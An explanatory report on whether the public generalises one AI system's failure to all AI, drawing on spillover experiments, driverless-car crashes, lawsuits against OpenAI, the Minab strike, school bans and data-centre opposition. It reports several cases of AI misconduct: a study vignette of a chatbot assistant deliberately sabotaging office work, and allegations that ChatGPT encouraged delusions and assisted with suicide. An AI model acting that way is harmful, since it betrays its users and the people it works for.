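The 2023 figures are probably too low for late 2026, now that leaders of AI companies have called for a slowdown. A Reuters/Ipsos poll of more than 4,400 adults in August 2025 found that 67% thought AI would have consequences beyond our control, according to Futurism's *The Average Person Is Far More Scared of AI*. But respondents may have been thinking of unemployment or fake videos, which worried even more of them. The demand for human control in the October 2026 poll is also hard to interpret, because people can want the government to prevent something without thinking it likely.

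The risk of AI systems escaping human control is clearly involuntary, because nobody could opt out of it, whereas someone who dislikes chatbots can avoid most of them. It is harder to predict how much people would dread that risk. They might find it terrifying, or so far-fetched that they can discuss it calmly, and only a survey that describes it to them can settle which.

It is also unclear whether people distinguish between the two hazards. Theusch told the Associated Press that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks, but in the same interview he mentioned *The Terminator*, "where the robots came back and killed everybody".

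## Is one AI system's failure held against all AI?

People who think of AI as a single thing may hold one system's failure against others that had no part in it. This is a form of spillover, in which people apply their judgement of one member of a category to its other members. Several research teams have tested for it by telling people about one AI system's failure and then asking them about another system. They found clear spillover, often more than when one person fails and people are asked about another person. The effect is harder to find after real accidents.

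### Mistakes with benefits

In 2016, Arkansas began using an algorithm to decide how many hours of home care disabled residents should get. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, had been getting 56 hours a week, and the algorithm cut this to 32. Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023), in *Algorithmic Transference*, had 205 Americans read a news article about her. Some read that an algorithm had made the decision, and others that a person had. The first group then rated how likely another algorithm, used by Kentucky, was to make wrong calculations, and the second group rated another person working for Kentucky. On a scale from 1 (unlikely) to 7 (likely), the average rating was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person.

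Longoni and colleagues ran 13 such studies with 3,724 participants in total, and registered their plans for each one in advance. These are six of them:

| What went wrong | Participants | Another algorithm will fail | Another person will fail | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home care hours, Arkansas | 205 online workers | 5.32 | 4.84 | 0.36 |
| Welfare payments, Britain | 300 people representative of the US | 4.81 | 4.30 | 0.35 |
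| False accusations of fraud, Michigan | 202 people in technology | 5.30 | 4.78 | 0.34 |
| Unemployment benefits, Michigan | 502 online workers | 5.44 | 4.77 | 0.55 |
| Cash aid for poor families, Michigan | 201 parents and expectant parents | 5.24 | 4.24 | 0.63 |
| Police monitoring of child abuse, Allegheny County | 200 people | 5.42 | 4.45 | 0.99 |

The effect size is the gap between the two averages divided by the standard deviation of the ratings. If we pick one reader of each version at random, the one who read about the algorithm gives the higher rating about 60% of the time when the effect size is 0.35, and about 76% of the time when it is 0.99.

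Knowing about technology did not make people less likely to generalise. The participants in the fraud study worked or had trained in computing and other high-tech fields, and their results were much like everyone else's. In the unemployment study, scores on a 16-question test about AI made no difference either.

Longoni and colleagues think that people generalise because AI systems all seem alike. In the unemployment study, participants also rated how similar the algorithms, or the people, doing this work around the country were to one another. The algorithms scored 5.60 and the people 4.46, and this difference statistically accounted for about 70% of the gap. In another study, the researchers told some participants that states hired different contractors, so their algorithms had very little in common. These participants rated the second algorithm 4.64 instead of 5.28, which was about the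 same as the rating for a person. Telling participants that a person would make the final decision with an algorithm's help also removed the gap.

The studies had no group that rated the second algorithm without first reading about a failure. Part of the gap may therefore reflect an existing belief that algorithms get benefits wrong more often than officials do, rather than a reaction to the Arkansas failure. Some participants learned that 35 to 40% of benefit calculations are wrong, but not whether algorithms or people make more of the mistakes. The contractor study's result is harder to explain this way, although telling participants that algorithms differ also hints at the answer the researchers expect.

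Three of the studies measured avoidance as well as opinion. In the cash aid study, participants rated how likely they would be to apply if they needed the money, from 1 (likely) to 7 (unlikely). The average was 3.97 if their own state used an algorithm and 2.93 if it used a person. If people behaved as they said, some families would miss out on aid because of a mistake in another state.

People generalized less from a failure when they saw it as a company's. In a further study, 299 participants read about a scandal involving an algorithm, a person or a brand, and rated how likely another of the same kind was to fail. The average rating was 5.14 for the algorithm, 4.46 for the person and 4.21 for the brand.

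### Sabotage at the office

In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2025) tested the effect of misconduct rather than mistakes. In their first study, 720 Americans read about an office assistant, either a chatbot or a person, whose department had an important deadline. In one version, the assistant deliberately downloads malicious software as an excuse for falling behind, and coworkers get into trouble for the delays. In the other, the assistant installs ordinary software and work continues as usual. Participants then rated how likely chatbot assistants or human assistants in general were to act immorally. Comparing responses to the two versions shows how much the sabotage itself changed opinions.

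A second study, with 684 people, named the assistant Ezal and asked about AIs and humans in general. These are the average ratings of the group that the assistant belonged to, from 1 to 7, with higher numbers for more immoral:

| Assistant | Group rated | After ordinary work | After sabotage | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed chatbot | Chatbot assistants | 2.74 | 3.93 | 1.19 |
| Unnamed person | Human personal assistants | 2.67 | 3.49 | 0.82 |
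| AI named Ezal | AIs in general | 2.51 | 3.61 | 1.10 |
| Human named Ezal | Humans in general | 4.05 | 4.15 | 0.10 |

In the first study, sabotage damaged the reputations of both AIs and humans, and the difference between the two effects (1.19 and 0.82) was not quite statistically significant. In the second, sabotage damaged the reputation of AIs by about 0.8 standard deviations and had no significant effect on that of humans.

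Between the studies, Manoli and colleagues added the name, widened the group from assistants to all humans or all AIs, and had everyone rate both groups. Because all three changed together, the results don't establish that a name protects humans but not AIs from spillover. The wider group could explain the result by itself, since people learn little about humanity from one dishonest office worker, just as they learn little about railways from one more train wreck.

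The "double standard" also concerns only how far opinions moved. Even after reading about the sabotage, people thought AIs less immoral than humans. Manoli and colleagues suggested that AIs seem more alike than humans do, but did not test this.

### Alike, or unable to learn?

*Once One Fails, All Are Suspect* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in different contexts. People again generalised more from an AI's error than from a comparable human error, but this seemed to have a different cause, their belief that AI is inflexible and unable to learn from its mistakes.

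The two explanations call for different remedies. If people think AI systems are all alike, a company can limit the damage from a rival's failure by showing how its own product differs. If people think AI cannot learn, the company whose system failed needs to show that it has corrected the fault. Longoni and colleagues cite earlier research that fits the second explanation. Seeing mistakes reduced people's reliance on an algorithm more than their reliance on a human adviser, unless the algorithm could learn. People may hold both beliefs, since a machine that never learns will presumably repeat its mistake, and so will any machine like it.

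Spillover also happens when people use AI systems rather than read about them. Richardson, Sachin and Schecter (2024), in *One Bad Apple*, had people do several tasks with the help of different algorithms. One algorithm's poor performance made people less willing to use unrelated ones, according to a summary by Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*.

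Biswas and colleagues measured how much people's judgement of an AI on one task carries over to its next task. The 240 participants worked with a simulated AI that checked grammar, planned trips and answered questions about pictures, with a fixed accuracy for each task. When people's estimate of its accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task, their estimate at the start of the next was 3 to 4 points higher. Most of the judgement did not carry over, and the part that did could raise the next estimate as well as lower it.

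### What short experiments miss

Most of these experiments lasted minutes and dealt with errors or misconduct that caused no deaths. They measured opinions and intentions immediately afterwards, so they cannot show whether people would still avoid AI a month later. The benefits studies also referred only to "an algorithm", whereas people outside a laboratory deal with named products. Someone who has used a chatbot every day for a year can judge it by much more than a news story about a different chatbot.

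Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, went further and measured what people did. They showed 905 current or expecting parents real failures by Dewey, a chatbot that answers questions about parenting. All the answers were equally useless, but some were stranger than others. For example, a parent who asks which car seat to buy might get advice on where to install one or, more strangely, on the best brand of baby food.

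Of the parents who saw the stranger answers, 39% chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles, compared with 49% of the others. Only 1.3% (about six people) went on to use Dewey, compared with 3.3% (about fifteen). These numbers are so small that the effect on later use is uncertain. The experiment also concerned trust only in the chatbot that had failed.

Dreyfuss and Raux found that people can also generalise too generously. In another experiment, participants chose between a human and an AI for maths problems. The AI was better at problems that humans find hard and worse at easy ones. After 60 rounds of practice, 34% still chose the AI for both kinds when it had a name and a human-like manner, compared with 15% when the researchers presented it as a black box.

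### Accidents with driverless cars

Driverless cars are a good test of spillover because several companies make them, the accidents have exact dates, and researchers have surveyed people about them for a decade. In March 2018, one of Uber's test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Five days later, a Tesla driver in California died while using Autopilot, which helps with steering but still requires a driver. Toyota and the chipmaker Nvidia suspended their tests on public roads after Herzberg's death.

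The public also became more afraid of self-driving cars in general. In regular surveys by the American Automobile Association (AAA), the share of drivers who said they would be afraid to ride in one rose from 63% in late 2017 to 73% after the crashes (Hawkins, *Self-driving car crashes put a dent in consumer trust, poll says*). A 10-point rise is unlikely to be chance in surveys of about a thousand people. That August, a man in Chandler, next to Tempe, pointed a revolver at a van belonging to Waymo, a sister company of Google. He told police that he hated the cars and mentioned that Uber had killed someone.

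But 78% of Americans in the AAA survey were already afraid in early 2017, a year before either death, according to Fortune (2017). The crashes seem to have reversed much of a recent improvement rather than created a new fear. Automotive Fleet's *Most Drivers Remain Fearful of Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) reported that more than seven in ten drivers were still afraid a year after the crashes. By 2022, the share had fallen to 55%. Waymo began charging for rides in Tempe and neighbouring suburbs in December 2018, less than nine months after Herzberg died in Tempe.

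**Cruise and Waymo.** The second major accident is more informative because Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, and Waymo were both running driverless taxis in San Francisco. In October 2023, a human driver there hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits and accused the company of withholding video of the dragging. Cruise took its cars off the road, and in August 2024 it was still using human safety drivers, according to Fortune (2024). General Motors stopped funding the taxi service that December.

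Fear of self-driving cars did not rise after the Cruise accident, but it had jumped earlier, from 55% in 2022 to 68% in early 2023. CarList's *Self-Driving Technology Concerns On The Rise* singled out Tesla's Autopilot in the debate over why, so some of that jump may have been spillover from cars that still need a driver. F&I and Showroom's *Drivers Fear Driverless Tech* (2025) reported that the share who were afraid was 66% in January 2024, three months after the accident, and 61% a year later. Puma's *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists* reported that the share who would trust a self-driving car rose from 9% to 13% over that last year.

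Waymo's business grew quickly. In a January 2024 letter to its regulator, Waymo (2024) reported giving tens of thousands of paid rides a week in San Francisco. KTVU's *Waymo ridership skyrocketed in SF this year* cites the regulator's data, which show that Waymo's driverless rides in the city rose from 77,000 that January to more than 312,000 in August. Our World in Data's *Track driverless taxi usage in California* shows that passengers across the state travelled less than half a million miles a month in driverless taxis until mid-2024, and nearly five million a month by September 2025. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo gave about 1.5 million rides in the state in September 2026, a monthly record.

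The accident that helped end Cruise's taxi service therefore did no visible harm to Waymo, its closest rival. One reason may be that people blamed Cruise for hiding the facts, a failure of the company more than of its software. That would fit Longoni and colleagues' finding that scandals spread less between brands than between algorithms. Waymo was also the obvious alternative for former Cruise passengers.

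However, Waymo's ride counts can grow tenfold while most of the public avoids its cars, because they depend on how many cars it has and where it may operate, and they leave out people who refuse to ride. In February 2026, only 5% of American adults said they had ever ridden in a driverless car, and 71% said they would be uncomfortable doing so (Bishop, 2026, *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car*).

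A separate survey, the AAA Foundation's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026), also found the opposite trend from AAA's fear figures, with drivers becoming less comfortable with the idea of robotaxis over those six years. The difference may be because the survey included only drivers who knew something about vehicle automation and asked about comfort instead of fear. The same drivers became more comfortable with fully automated trains and subways, so whatever put them off robotaxis did not spread to all self-driving machines.

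In the survey that Bishop reported, 40% of people who had ridden in a driverless car said they would be extremely or very comfortable riding in one, compared with 5% of everyone else. Part of that gap must arise because nervous people are less likely to have tried one. But *Americans are warming up to the idea of autonomous vehicles, survey finds* (Marketplace, 2026) reports that in an October 2026 survey by Cox Automotive, 83% of those who had taken a ride said it had improved their opinion. About a fifth of Cox's respondents had ridden in a robotaxi, four times the share in the February survey, so Cox's respondents may not be typical of the public.

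Experience may also help people tell companies apart. Fox 7 Austin's *Poll* reported on a survey in three Texas cities:

| City | Think self-driving cars are safe | Think Tesla should not run its robotaxis |
|---|---|---|
| Austin | 36% | 73% |
| Dallas | 25% | 60% |
| Houston | 22% | 65% |

In a poll comparing cities, people in Austin had the best opinion of self-driving cars in general and the worst opinion of Tesla's. We would expect the opposite if they simply held Tesla's crashes against the whole industry. The evidence is only suggestive, because a group campaigning for stricter rules ran the poll and the cities differ in other ways. Austin residents have also made dozens of complaints about Waymo's cars, including some about illegally passing school buses.

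### The lawsuits against OpenAI and the strike in Minab

Two other events involved more serious harm, but their effects on the use of AI are much harder to trace. On 14 October 2026, eight American states sued OpenAI, following Florida's suit in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) reports that the states accuse the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe when it was not, especially for children. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI responds that it has built strong protections for different ages.

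The states' suits are too recent for their effects to appear in most surveys. Families began filing similar suits earlier, against Character.AI in 2024 and against OpenAI in August 2025. Americans' use of chatbots kept growing until at least February 2026, so the families' suits did not stop the growth, but they could have slowed it or put off particular groups, such as parents of teenagers.

To detect spillover, researchers would need to track the use of several chatbots at once. If people left ChatGPT for its competitors, the damage would be limited to one company, as it apparently was with Cruise. If they also gave up chatbots that no state had sued, the damage would have spread beyond it. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison yet.

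The other event was an airstrike that killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, Iran, during the war that the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, 2026) described press reports in which American officials blamed the strike on outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The US military was choosing targets with the help of Maven, a system from the software company Palantir that reportedly used Anthropic's Claude. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Anthropic's chief executive said in June that a human makes the final decision, and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played. By late November, the Pentagon had not released its findings.

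Polls show no obvious shift in opinion after the strike. The share of Americans who thought AI was moving too fast was about the same in October as shortly before the war, though the polls differed in wording and would miss a small change. The polls also do not measure whether anyone stopped using Claude or another chatbot.

People may also blame the humans involved more than the AI. Manoli and colleagues describe an experiment by Stuart and Kneer in which 513 people read about risky decisions by a person, a company or an AI. When a decision caused harm, participants blamed the AI less than the person or the company. In Minab, people could blame the analysts who supplied the intelligence, the officers who approved the target and the politicians who started the war, among others. If investigators concluded that software had picked the school and nobody had checked, the public might react quite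 differently.

### School bans

In September 2026, the two largest American school districts announced bans on students' use of generative AI. New York City's ban covers elementary and middle schools, while Los Angeles's is a moratorium for all students, according to Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* (2026). The bans look like broad stigma in one respect, because they cover a whole class of products, including any that might help children learn.

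But a school can ban something without considering it tainted. Los Angeles banned phones during the school day in February 2025, and New York State did so that autumn. Few of the adults who supported those bans gave up their own phones. New York's AI ban also ends before high school, which suggests it reflects a judgement about what suits younger children more than a fear of the technology.

The schools also have reasonable doubts about whether AI helps. Education Week's *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning? The Answer Isn't So Simple* (2026) reports that a Stanford review of 1,686 papers on AI in education found only 52 studies that could test cause and effect. Students generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently. A teacher who wants children to write their own essays has a good reason to forbid chatbots,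 even if the chatbots are safe.

The bans would be better evidence of stigma if they continued after a particular product proved useful, or if parents also objected to teachers using AI to make timetables. New York has reversed a ban before. It blocked ChatGPT on school devices in January 2023 and dropped the policy about four months later.

### Opposition to data centres

The AI boom has led companies to build many more data centres. Data Center Watch, a project that tracks local opposition in the United States, counted $64 billion of projects that opponents had helped to block or delay between May 2024 and March 2025. Residents complained mainly about electricity bills, water use, noise, property values and the loss of open land. In the November 2026 midterm elections, candidates of both parties campaigned on utility bills and data centres' effect on them, according to the law firm WilmerHale's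 *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026).

None of these complaints requires fear of AI, and similar ones were common before ChatGPT. Amsterdam stopped approving new data centres for a year in 2019 because they took up too much land and electricity. In early 2022, Ireland's grid operator said it would not connect new data centres around Dublin for several years. That summer, Meta dropped plans for an enormous data centre in the Dutch town of Zeewolde after strong local opposition. These buildings were for websites, social media and online storage, which residents presumably kept using.

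Dislike of AI may still add to the opposition to data centers. A person who worries that AI will take their job cannot vote on what OpenAI builds, but they can speak at a council meeting about a data center near their home. They may also find it more effective to object to its water use, since a planning board has to consider water and may have no power to consider unemployment. The reasons people give in public could therefore understate their dislike of AI.

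A better test would be to propose the same building to everyone, with the same noise and effect on bills, but tell some people it was for AI and others it was for storing photographs. Any extra opposition to the AI version would be a sign of stigma. Researchers could also check whether opponents give up once a developer fixes the problem they complained about, but the result can be hard to interpret. In August 2025, the city council of Tucson, Arizona, rejected a data centre called Project Blue after residents objected to its water and power use. The developer switched to a cooling system that needs very little water and continued outside the city limits. Opponents kept fighting the project, which could reflect dislike of AI or just concern about the enormous amount of electricity it still needed.
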